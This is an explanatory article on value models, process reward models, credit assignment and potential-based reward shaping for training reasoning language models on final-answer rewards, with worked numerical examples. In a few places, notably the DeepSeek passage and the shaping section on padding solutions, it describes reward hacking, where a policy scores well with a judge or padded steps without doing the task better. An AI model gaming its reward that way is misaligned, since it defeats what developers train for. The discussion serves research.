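# Value functions and step rewards in language-model reasoning scored only on the final answer

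## A chain of reasoning with one reward at the end

In reinforcement learning, a value function gives the reward that a learner can still expect from the point it has reached. A step reward is a score for a single step on its own. Both matter in training reasoning models, which are language models that write out lengthy working before they answer. Developers often train these models by scoring each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score comes after thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and doesn't show which of them helped.

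A developer who wants finer guidance can estimate, at each point in the attempt, the chance that it will end in a right answer. Another option is to score the intermediate steps, usually with a second model called a process reward model. Opinion on using value models for the first option has shifted more than once. Early systems that learned from human ratings relied mostly on proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that trains a value model alongside the language model. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source developers largely gave up the value model after DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese system, reasoned well without one. The developers cited its memory use, its unreliable estimates and the simplicity of training without it. More recent results with value models have revived interest in them.

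### Writing as a sequence of decisions

In reinforcement learning, a learner observes a situation, acts and collects reward. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the idea with a thermostat. The situation is the room temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. A language model working on a mathematics problem can be described in the same terms.

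The *state* is the prompt plus everything generated so far, and the *action* is the next token. The *policy* is the language model itself, which gives a probability to each possible next token. The new state is the old text with the chosen token added, so the current state and the action fully determine it. The attempt stops when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. One complete attempt sampled from the policy is a *rollout*, and the *horizon* is the number of decisions before the reward arrives. *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model reasoning this way, with every intermediate reward set to zero and a checking program giving a *terminal reward* of 1 or 0 at the end.

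Researchers can partly choose how much counts as one action. Many implementations, Lambert points out, treat the entire answer as one action, which reduces the horizon to a single decision. For agents, which are language models that run commands, browse the web or edit files, researchers often treat one whole turn as an action. *AdaStep* (2026) describes an agent's task as a series of such actions, each potentially thousands of tokens long. An agent's action also does more than append text. In his survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), Zhang notes that the next state depends on what a tool or web page returns, which can vary from one try to the next, and that the model sees only part of its environment.

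### Why the final answer gets the score

A simple program can check a final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training that used such checks. For mathematics, the model had to put its answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, and a rule compared it with the known answer. For competition programming, a compiler ran the code against a set of test cases. A second rule, with equal weight, rewarded the model for enclosing its reasoning in the required tags. Neither rule covered the content of the reasoning, which DeepSeek left free because it hypothesized that human-defined patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

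Intermediate steps rarely allow a check of this kind. A line such as "try substituting y for x²" has no reference answer. It may be valid but useless, or a false start that the model abandons two lines later, and one problem can have several good solutions that share almost no steps. At the scale of modern training, the judge of each step is therefore usually another neural network. DeepSeek decided against neural reward models for its reasoning tasks, whether they scored outcomes or processes. It cited reward hacking, in which the policy finds ways to score well with the judge without doing the task better. Retraining the judge would also have taken a good deal of compute.

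Zhang examined 42 papers on the subject in full, and 32 of them proposed a method to address the lack of a reliable check on intermediate steps. None of the other five difficulties in the audit came up as often. The 42 papers are not a random sample, so the proportion is only a rough guide to the field.

Scoring the answer alone has a cost too. The rule gives full marks to faulty working that happens to end in the right place.

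### How long the chains are

Zhang puts the length of a chain of reasoning at about 500 tokens for grade-school word problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Models from 2026 often write more than that. On a set of hard problems, *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged about 20,000 to 27,000 output tokens per problem, depending on difficulty. Three Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6, averaged about 54,000 to 68,000. In *OEIS-Equiv* (2026), several models attempted equivalence proofs at their highest reasoning effort, with median lengths between 60,800 and 114,000 tokens. Nearly all of those attempts failed, so greater length does not indicate progress.

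Training runs in research papers tend to use shorter attempts, presumably to save compute. Wei and colleagues capped their mathematics attempts at 4,096 tokens, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a cap of 8,192 in *TPPO*. DeepSeek allowed 32,768 tokens per attempt at first and 65,536 later in its run. This difference may limit how far the papers' results carry over to the strongest models.

Agents work over many turns. *Interlock* (2026) reports that 32,370 completed agent runs averaged about 84,000 tokens, 28 turns and 42 tool calls each. *Long-MDR* (2026) trained research agents with room for 128,000 tokens and more than 75 turns of tool use. A run can also outgrow the model's context window. In *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent that is about to run out of space summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary and its latest turns, up to three times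 per run. One reward for the finished task then has to train both the coding and the summaries.

An agent's total token count overstates its horizon, because only the tokens that the model writes are decisions. In the multi-hour software tasks of *SWE-Marathon* (2026), the model wrote roughly 0.5% of all the tokens processed. Most of the rest was earlier context that the software sent again with every call.

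Decisions also differ in how much they matter. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) follows one run of 98 actions over 22 minutes. The two that mattered were the only ones that changed anything outside the agent. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person.

### The policy gradient and the credit assignment problem

Training adjusts the policy so that its average terminal reward goes up. The usual tool is the *policy gradient*. The trainer samples some rollouts, scores them, and changes the model's parameters so that the tokens in high-scoring rollouts become more likely. In symbols:

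∇J(θ) = E[ R · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, and J(θ) is the average reward of its rollouts. R is the terminal reward of one rollout, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ in state sₜ. The symbol ∇ means the gradient, the direction to move the parameters to raise a quantity fastest. The sum runs over every action in the rollout, and E is an average over many rollouts.

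The formula follows from how a rollout is generated. The rollout's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum with one term per token. For an agent, the product also includes the probabilities of the tools' outputs, but these do not depend on θ, so they drop out of the gradient. The trainer therefore needs only rollouts and their scores, not a model of the outside world.

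Every token's term in the formula has the same multiplier, R. With a 0/1 reward, a failed rollout contributes nothing, and a successful one makes all of its tokens more likely, including mistakes the model later corrected. Trainers usually subtract a typical reward first, so that failed rollouts make their tokens less likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, subtracts the average reward of several rollouts of the same prompt. All the tokens in a rollout still have the same multiplier.

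Working out which actions earned the reward is called the *credit assignment problem*. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), most training methods for language models rely on the result of the whole rollout because their rewards are sparse and depend on the outcome. In Zhang's example of an agent, a single wrong tool call at the third turn can ruin a task, and dozens of correct actions after it then receive the same penalty.

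Sharing one number equally is correct on average. Tokens that improve the odds turn up more often in successful rollouts than in failed ones, and the undeserved credit cancels out over enough samples, but this takes many samples. For rewards between 0 and 1, and with some limits on the size of the individual terms, Wei and colleagues derived an upper bound on the variance of this estimate that grows in proportion to the horizon. The actual variance may grow more slowly than the bound, but in simulated control tasks they also measured more noise relative to the signal at longer horizons.

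Equal sharing of credit can still work well. With it, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Zhang calls equal credit a crude approximation that works for shorter chains, but that run had a cap of 65,536 tokens, which suggests that "shorter" chains can be fairly long. An argument for finer credit therefore has to show what it adds to a method that already works.

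### Value, action value and advantage

The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected terminal reward if the current policy continues from there. With 0/1 rewards, this is the probability that the attempt will succeed. Value depends on the policy, so the same half-finished proof might have a value of 0.9 for a strong model and 0.1 for a weak one, and its value changes as training changes the model.

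The *action value*, Q(s,a), is the expected terminal reward if the model takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. The *advantage* is the difference between the two:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The advantage of an action, Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better the action is than what the policy would do on average from the same state. A positive advantage means the action raised the chance of a correct final answer. Since V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) over the actions the policy might take, weighted by their probabilities, the advantages in any state average to zero under the same weights.

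For text, the action value takes a simpler form. In general, Q(s,a) is the reward that the action earns at once plus the expected value of the state that follows. When the model appends a token, only one state can follow: the old text with the new token on the end, here written s′. Before the end of the rollout the immediate reward is zero. That leaves

Q(s,a) = V(s′), and so A(s,a) = V(s′) − V(s).

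The advantage of a step is the change in the chance of success from before the step to after it. At the last token, the actual reward replaces V(s′). When an agent's action calls a tool, several next states are possible, and Q(s,a) is the average of their values.

Replacing R in the policy gradient with each action's advantage leaves the average update the same, but lets the multiplier differ from token to token, as credit assignment requires. The true values are unknown, so a trainer has to estimate them.

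One way to estimate the chance of success from a given point is to let the model continue from there many times and count the successes. Wang and colleagues did this at several points in real solutions and found that a few words could change the estimate greatly. In one solution, the model correctly wrote that sin² x = 0 but then claimed that x = 0 was the only solution, although the sine is zero at every multiple of π. That claim lowered the estimated chance of success by 0.992. In another solution, a correct counting step raised it by 0.430.

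### A small example

Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, so the starting state has a value of 0.5. Each step in its solution is a run of many tokens that counts as one action. The model opens with step A or step B, equally often. A is a good approach that leads to a state with value 0.8, while B is a poor one that leads to a state with value 0.2. After A, the model does some algebra. Three times in four it gets the algebra right, and success is then certain. Otherwise it makes a slip, and the value drops to 0.2 rather than 0 because the model sometimes notices the mistake and recovers.

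| State | How often the policy gets there | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Start | always | 0.5 |
| After A | half of all rollouts | 0.8 |
| After B | half of all rollouts | 0.2 |
| After A and correct algebra | three in four of the rollouts that begin with A | 1.0 |
| After A and a slip | one in four of the rollouts that begin with A | 0.2 |

The value of each state should equal the average value of the states that can follow it, weighted by their probabilities. After A, the average is 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8. At the start, it is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Both agree with the table.

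Counting rollouts gives the same result. Of 1,000 attempts, 500 begin with A. Of those 500, 375 get the algebra right and all succeed, while 125 make the slip and 25 of them recover. The other 500 attempts begin with B, and 100 of them succeed, which brings the total to 500 successes in 1,000 attempts.

Each step only adds text and earns no reward itself, so the table gives the action values directly. At the start, Q is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. After A, it is 1.0 for correct algebra and 0.2 for the slip.

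Now suppose the trainer samples a single rollout in which the model chooses A, makes the slip, fails to notice it and gives a wrong answer, so the terminal reward is 0. This happens in one attempt in ten (0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8).

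## What reward models and value models each predict

A trainer might want to score the failed rollout in the example at two points, the end of step A and the end of the slip. The terminal reward of 0 does not distinguish them. Researchers use several kinds of score that could, but the names of these scores don't reliably indicate what they measure.

The *reward function* is the rule that assigns rewards. Here it is the program that checks the final answer, so it involves no prediction and gives a reward of 0 at every earlier step.

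An *outcome reward model* (ORM) predicts whether a solution's final answer is correct. To train one, developers collect finished solutions, check their final answers and label every token in each solution with the result. The model can then estimate the probability of a correct answer at any point in a new solution, although some developers use only the estimate at the last token.

A *process reward model* (PRM) gives a score at the end of each step. The meaning of the score depends on the model's training labels, and two kinds of label are common.

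A *value model* predicts the value of each state under the current policy. Its training targets normally come from that policy's recent rollouts. A value model trained alongside the policy is called a *critic*.

| Object | What it gives | Source of training targets | After A | After the slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Reward for the step just taken | None: a program computes it | 0 | 0 |
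| ORM | Chance that the final answer is correct | Finished solutions with checked answers | about 0.8 | about 0.2 |
| PRM, correctness labels | Whether the step is correct | A person or language model judging each step | correct | incorrect |
| PRM, sampled labels | Chance of success after the step | Several continuations from each step | about 0.8 | about 0.2 |
| Value model | Expected terminal reward | Rollouts from the current policy | about 0.8 | about 0.2 |

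Three rows of the table have the same numbers. An ORM and a value model can use the same architecture and both give a number at every token, so Lambert separates them mainly by where their targets come from. For a prediction p, the usual ORM loss is −log p when the answer is right and −log(1 − p) when it is wrong. Of the 500 solutions in the example that begin with A, 400 succeed, so the average loss at that point is −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.8. That is the value of the state for the policy that wrote the training solutions. An ORM is in effect a value model for a fixed policy, and its numbers in the table assume that the example's policy wrote the training solutions.

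### Process reward models that judge correctness

The best-known human labels for steps come from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). People read solutions by a model built on GPT-4 and marked each step positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps were subtly misleading, or technically valid but poor suggestions. The dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. The researchers mostly chose solutions that had wrong answers but that their best PRM so far had scored highly.

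The process reward model (PRM) in "Let's Verify Step by Step" estimates the probability that each step is correct, then multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. When the PRM chose among many solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, it was right 78.2% of the time. An outcome reward model (ORM) with roughly ten times as much training data did only slightly better than a majority vote among the answers. Step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that trained both kinds of model on identical solutions. All of these tests measured how well the models chose among finished solutions, and the researchers deliberately did not use the PRM to train the model that wrote them.

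Lightman and colleagues used labels only up to the first mistake in a solution, which kept the labeling cheap and avoided having to define correctness for later steps. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that steps after an error inherit it, so whether any one of them is correct has no clear answer. That paper therefore labels the whole solution so far, and once a solution has gone wrong, it stays labeled as wrong. Value, however, can recover after an error. In the example, it drops to 0.2 after the slip but would climb back toward 1 if the model noticed the mistake and fixed it.

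Human labels can also include some judgment about the future. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) had people mark the first significant error. According to *AutoPRM* (2024), this meant a step that was incorrect or that made the right solution unreachable unless the solver revised it. The second condition concerns what later steps can still reach, but it does not depend on how skilled a particular policy is. The 2022 study also found that feedback on answers was enough to get few wrong answers and needed fewer labels, but getting few reasoning errors took feedback on steps or an approximation of it.

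### Process reward models that estimate success

Human step labels are expensive, so Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023) replaced them with sampling in *Math-Shepherd*. They defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". A separate language model, the completer, finished the solution eight times from the end of each step, and a program checked the answers. The soft label is the fraction of the eight answers that were right. The hard label is 1 if at least one was right and 0 otherwise.

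The soft label is a *Monte Carlo estimate* of value under the completer's policy, meaning the average reward of continuations sampled from the completer. For text, this number is also the action value of the step, and *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) classifies Math-Shepherd's scores as action values. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (2025) calls a model trained on such labels a "value-based process verifier".

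The hard label is much more lenient. After the slip in the example, each continuation succeeds with probability 0.2. The slip counts as a good step if at least one of eight continuations succeeds, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 0.83. *Math-Shepherd* trained its PRM on hard labels because they fitted a standard language-model training pipeline.

The term "process reward model" is still used for both ideas, and two papers from May 2026 define it in incompatible ways. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines the score as the probability that a step is correct, and acknowledges in a footnote that other researchers mean something closer to a value function. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines it as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the text so far. The second meaning is more natural for agents. *Program Learning with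 Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of an agent's individual action is often not clear-cut, so developers have to estimate it from how the task turns out.

The choice of label affects what a PRM is good at. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team trained PRMs on different labels and gave them two tests (*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, 2025). The first, ProcessBench, requires a model to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score combines the model's accuracy on solutions with and without errors. In the second test, the PRM chose the best of eight solutions to a problem.

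| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy of best-of-8 choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Sampled continuations (Qwen) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Sampled continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |

Human labels did best at finding errors, and Qwen's sampled labels did best at picking right answers. Both results are what the definitions would suggest, but the evidence is stronger for the first. The best-of-8 results differ by less than two points, and a simple majority vote beat all of them with 66.2%. PRM800K also contains different solutions from the other datasets. The cleanest comparison is between the judge's labels and Qwen's sampled labels, because they covered the same 860,000 solutions. They agreed on where the error was, or that there was none, in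 only about 40% of the solutions. Some of the disagreement must come from the judge's mistakes and from sampling noise.

### The process Q-value model

Li and Li (2024) made the connection with value explicit in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*. Their process Q-value model (PQM) scores a step as log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that a policy will reach the right answer after taking that step. This form allows the score to be any real number.

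Li and Li assume a near-ideal policy, which usually follows a correct step with another correct one and succeeds more often from correct steps than from wrong ones. Under this assumption, each further correct step raises the chance of success because it leaves fewer opportunities to go wrong, and each further wrong step lowers it because it leaves fewer opportunities to recover. PQM learns to rank the steps of a solution in the order this implies, with a wide gap between the correct and the wrong ones. As a check, Li and Li used the strong open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to sample 32 continuations from each step of 256 solutions. The chance of success was generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones.

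They also prove that correctness is a limiting case of value. If a correct step always leads to another correct step and a wrong step always leads to another wrong one, the probability of success is 1 after every correct step and 0 after every wrong step. A PRM that judges correctness is therefore a value model for a policy that behaves this way.

In Zhang and colleagues' results, Qwen's sampled labels gave the best F1 of the four on the grade-school problems in ProcessBench, 74.0 against 68.2 for human labels. A capable completer rarely makes mistakes on such problems, so a low success rate is good evidence of an error, which may explain this exception.

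PQM also chose better solutions than an ordinary PRM trained on the same Math-Shepherd data. On a 500-problem test, PQM reached 51.4% accuracy when picking from 128 attempts per problem by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, compared with 39.8% for the ordinary PRM. The gains were only 2 to 3 points with attempts by two weaker models. Since the labels were the same, the improvement came from ranking the steps against one another.

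The ranking can miss a model's chance of recovering from an error, as one of Li and Li's examples shows. A model solving x = √(11 − 2x) + 4 drops a minus sign in the fourth step. PQM's estimated chance of success falls from 0.482 to 0.004, while the ordinary PRM's score falls only from 0.848 to 0.628. Two steps later the model writes the factors (x − 5)(x − 1), which are correct even though they don't follow from its faulty equation. It now needs only to test both roots in the original equation, which would rule out 1 and leave the right answer, 5. PQM's estimate nevertheless falls further, to 0.002. The model does go on to give both roots, so its answer is wrong, but PQM's training data counts every step after the first error as wrong, which gives it little chance to learn about recoveries that a true value would take into account.

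### Four cases where correctness and value differ

A step can be true but useless. For example, a model might write that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees while solving a problem that doesn't involve angles. A correctness label for this step would be positive, or perhaps neutral under the PRM800K rules. The value stays where it was, say at 0.8. That number reflects the model's earlier steps, so it would be misleading as a score for this one. The advantage, which is the change in value, is zero.

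Conversely, an error that the policy reliably corrects barely lowers the value. Suppose the model in the running example corrected its algebra slip 19 times in 20 and then always succeeded. The value after the slip would be 0.95. The value after A would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.95, or about 0.99, so the slip would lower the value by only about 0.04. A correctness label would still mark the slip as wrong, and under the stricter definition it would also mark everything after the slip as wrong. This difference matters for reasoning models, which often write down a false start and then abandon it.

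A correct step can also lower the value by leading into a route that is too hard for the policy. For example, the model might turn a geometry problem into a valid system of four equations that it can solve only one time in ten. If the value was 0.5 before that step, it falls to 0.1. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that a logically correct step need not raise the chance of a correct answer. A similar effect may explain why, on the olympiad problems in ProcessBench, the PRM trained on Qwen's sampled labels accepted only 41.3% of the flawless solutions, while the one trained on the judge's labels accepted 97.1%. But sampled labels do not always err in this direction. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's sampled labels accepted 93.8% of the flawless solutions but located only 7.4% of the errors.

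Finally, suppose a stronger policy continues from the same four equations and can solve them nine times in ten. The value rises from 0.1 to 0.9, while the correctness label stays the same. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) writes both the soft and the hard label as functions of the policy that samples the continuations. In Math-Shepherd, the completer was LLemma-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, so the PRM's scores reflected what that model could finish, even when the PRM scored solutions by models with up to 70 billion.

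A step's correctness and its value don't determine each other, so a developer may want both. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) trains one model to score each step for correctness and for value. The correctness labels come from another language model, DeepSeek-V3, and the value labels come from sampled continuations.

### Reward models as value functions

Reward models that learn from preferences are also related to value functions. Such a model is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt to score the preferred one higher. Training uses only the score at the last token, so the scores at earlier tokens are mostly noise. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) proposes temporally coherent reward modeling (TCRM), which addresses this by training the score at every token to predict the final score.

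TCRM adds two penalties to the usual loss. If rₖ is the score at token k and r_K the score at the last token, they are

Σₖ (rₖ − r_K)² and Σₖ (rₖ − rₖ₊₁)².

With both penalties, training changes only the earlier score and holds the later one fixed. The first penalty is lowest when rₖ equals the average final score of responses that begin with the same k tokens. A value model learns from complete rollouts in the same way, except that it uses an observed reward, while the final score here comes from the model being trained. The second penalty moves each score toward the next one, as in *bootstrapping*, where a critic learns from its own later prediction instead of the reward it received.

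The training needs no labels beyond the original preferences. Nikulkov tested how well the models could predict the better of two responses from only the first half of each. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, improved from 60.1% to 88.9% accuracy, and its accuracy on complete responses stayed at about 93.5%. A model with 1.7 billion parameters improved only from 52.3% to 57.6%. The paper's title therefore overstates the case for ordinary reward models, since most did little better than guessing before the extra training.

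For ProcessBench, Nikulkov trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics solutions, using only labels for the final answers. A step counted as wrong if the score dropped far enough between its start and its end. The average F1 was 44.9, slightly above the 43.2 of the best earlier method that used only outcome labels. Among PRMs trained on step labels, the results varied widely:

| Model | Labels | ProcessBench F1 |
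|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Steps | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Steps | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Steps | 56.5 |
| TCRM, Llama 3.1 8B | Final answers | 44.9 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Steps | 42.1 |
| RLHFlow-Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Mistral | Steps | 28.4 |

A drop in value is thus a usable sign of an error, but the best models of similar size trained with step labels score far higher. This may be partly because Qwen built them on models specialized in mathematics. Training data also mattered for TCRM, which scored only 23.7 after training on general preferences. Nikulkov's own checks show that TCRM's scores only approximate the expected final score, since their errors were correlated with the scores themselves, which would not happen with true expectations.

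### Values change with the policy

Suppose training changes the model in the running example so that it chooses A nine times in ten and gets the algebra right nine times in ten. The value after A rises from 0.8 to 0.92, and the value at the start rises from 0.5 to about 0.85. A critic that had stopped learning would still predict 0.5 at the start, so the policy's now ordinary successes would exceed that prediction by too much. Training does not change the fact that the slip is an error.

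A critic therefore has to keep learning as the policy does. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes one round of training in which a fixed critic compared a game-playing agent's possible actions. The agent's success rate rose from 57.1% to 65.3%. To continue training, the developers would have to update the critic, because a better policy reaches new situations and proposes new actions. An ORM has the same weakness, and so does a PRM trained on sampled continuations, because their predictions depend on the policy that produced their training data.

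A value model can go out of date as the policy changes during training. Nikulkov used a frozen TCRM as both the reward model and the value model in a PPO run. The policy scored about as well as with a regular critic, and training used 27% less peak memory and took 19% less time per step. This was a fairly easy test, because responses had at most 1,024 tokens and a penalty discouraged the policy from moving far from where it started. The value also served only as a *baseline*, a number subtracted from the reward to reduce noise. An inaccurate baseline makes the updates noisier but does not push them in the wrong direction on average.

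A model that predicts correctness can become less accurate even though its training labels stay valid. Liu and colleagues found that most reward models do worse when the subject, the difficulty or even the format of the reasoning differs from their training data. A policy that learns to write in a new style could cause such a shift. Developers may then have to label solutions in the new style. They can keep the old correctness labels, but they would have to sample the old value targets again.

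## Why value can guide steps that earn no reward

Keeping a value model up to date takes work, so a developer needs a reason to prefer it to a model of the reward itself. The usual argument has four premises:

1. If only the final answer earns reward, the true reward for every earlier step is zero. A model that predicts it perfectly gives no guidance.
2. Value averages the final reward over the ways the attempt might continue, so it can change long before the end.
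3. If the values are exact, the change in value across a step is that step's advantage.
4. A model can learn value from final scores alone, without labels for the steps.

In *Reasoning Language Models*, a blueprint for building such systems, Besta, Barth and colleagues (2025) make a version of this argument. They describe a reward model's evaluation as local, because it covers one step, and a value model's as global, because it includes future rewards. Since rewards in reasoning tasks are sparse, they recommend a "process-based value model", which estimates value at intermediate steps. Their own system, x1, still gets its training signal from a program that checks final answers.

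One example is a model that substitutes y = √(1 − x²) while solving x² + y² = 1. A process reward model might score how good this step is, whether or not it leads to a solution. But if only the last step earns reward, the correct reward prediction for the substitution is 0. A state-value model would instead estimate the expected reward from the original equation, and an action-value model would estimate the expected reward from making the substitution and then continuing. The substitution covers only the upper half of the circle, so its value would depend on what the problem asks for.

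The first premise applies only to a model that predicts the reward the checking program actually gives. A PRM that scores steps for correctness predicts something else, and a developer can choose to use its scores as an additional reward. The argument therefore doesn't show that value is better than correctness scores.

### How value can change before the end

A chess player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong before the game ends. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, gives this example in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*, 2025). He also describes a model that explores an approach for a thousand steps and then concludes that the approach is unpromising. Training could use that conclusion to discourage the original choice of approach, even before the model proposes an answer.

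If the value estimates were exact, they would drop as soon as the model made a poor choice, because that choice already lowers the chance of a correct final answer. A critic still in training may lower its prediction only when the model writes that it is giving up. Over many updates, bootstrapping can move this drop earlier, toward the choice itself.

The critic can learn this from final scores because every state in a finished rollout has a known result. In the running example, many attempts share the state after A, and their results average 0.8. Real attempts almost never share a long stretch of text, so the critic has to generalize from similar states.

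Some theory supports learning about steps from final scores, though it applies only weakly to text. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* analyzes a method that fits a score to each step so that the scores add up to the attempt's total reward. If the data has enough coverage, training on these scores takes more attempts than training on the true step rewards, but only by a factor polynomial in the horizon. The paper's bound on the number of attempts needed for a given accuracy grows with the cube of the horizon.

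"Coverage" here compares how often the new policy and the policy that collected the data take a given action in a given state. Requiring coverage is a mild condition when many different attempts pass through the same states, as they do for a robot moving around a room. In text, the last state contains the whole attempt, so the data must cover entire attempts. The paper acknowledges this for token-by-token generation when it discusses a related training method.

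### Credit within a failed attempt

The failed attempt in the running example consisted of the good opening A, an algebra slip and a wrong answer.

| Step | Value before | Value after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Make the slip | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Miss the slip and answer wrongly | 0.2 | 0 (the actual reward) | −0.2 |

The changes add up to −0.5, the final reward of 0 minus the starting value of 0.5. The first step gets credit even though the attempt failed, and the slip gets most of the blame. If the trainer subtracted the average reward of 0.5 from the final score instead, all three steps would get −0.5.

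Successful attempts work the same way. If the model had noticed the slip and fixed it, the three changes in value would have been +0.3, −0.6 and +0.8, so the update would still discourage the slip.

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues that the reward for a step should measure "progress", meaning how much the step changes the chance of success. Crediting progress in failed attempts as well as successful ones encourages the model to try more ways to start, which matters most when the right approach isn't obvious.

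Setlur and colleagues also warn against scoring a step by the value after it, because that value partly depends on earlier steps. In the running example, choosing B and making the slip both lead to a value of 0.2, but choosing B lowers the value by 0.3 and the slip lowers it by 0.6. Their paper gives a similar example from search, where a program keeps only the two partial solutions with the highest values. The program keeps a step that lowered the chance of success by 0.05 and discards one that raised it by 0.20, because the discarded step started from a less promising state.

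### Potential-based shaping

A trainer may want to use changes in value as extra rewards. Adding rewards to guide learning is called *reward shaping*, and it can teach the wrong behavior. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates this with a bicycle that loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for each move toward the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point every time it goes forward and back. It does better by circling forever than by reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, a simulated cyclist similarly rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

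The remedy is to charge 3 points for each move back. Going forward and back then costs 2 points in total, exactly as it did without the bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general result. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and add this reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. In the running example γ = 1, so delay does not reduce a reward. The policy that was best before the change remains best, whatever potential the designer picks.

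Adding up the extra rewards over an attempt with T steps shows why:

Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The sum on the left runs from t = 0 to T − 1. It telescopes, meaning that every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so cancels. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every attempt, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The starting state s₀ is the prompt, so every attempt at the same problem loses the same amount, and the ranking of policies cannot change.

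With γ = 1 and the exact value as the potential, the extra reward for each step before the last is its change in value. At the last step, the model gets the final reward minus the value before that step. These rewards are the three numbers in the table, and their sum telescopes to the final reward minus the starting value, 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

The guarantee holds even if the potential is inaccurate, but an accurate potential is more useful. Klassen notes that the value function of the best policy would be an especially good choice. The best action in every state would then earn 0 on average, and any worse action would immediately earn less, so a learner could choose well by looking only one step ahead.

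Rewarding each step with the value itself has no such guarantee. Suppose that after choosing A, the model adds ten steps of padding that leave the value at 0.8. Those steps would add 8 points, eight times the reward for a correct answer, so a policy that maximized the total would pad its solutions up to the length limit. If each step were rewarded with the change in value instead, the padding would add nothing.

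*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favor longer attempts, and that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which attempts score best. For text, added rewards cannot change the ranking of policies if they have the same total for every possible attempt at a given prompt. Raw values used as added rewards usually don't meet this condition, which leaves room for reward hacking.

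Similarly, *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that a trainer can use the advantages of any fixed policy as step rewards without changing the best policy, while using its action values can lead to a worse one. The proof for advantages resembles the telescoping sum. The advantages that a fixed policy μ assigns to a new policy's steps add up, on average, to the new policy's success rate minus that of μ. Because the success rate of μ is constant, maximizing the total also maximizes the new policy's success rate.

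Training a critic alongside the policy complicates the guarantee, because the potential keeps changing. *Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes a prediction of the remaining length as the potential, notes that the standard result assumes a fixed potential. According to *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended the result to potentials that vary over time. A trainer can also score each batch of attempts with one frozen copy of the critic, so that the terms within each attempt still cancel.

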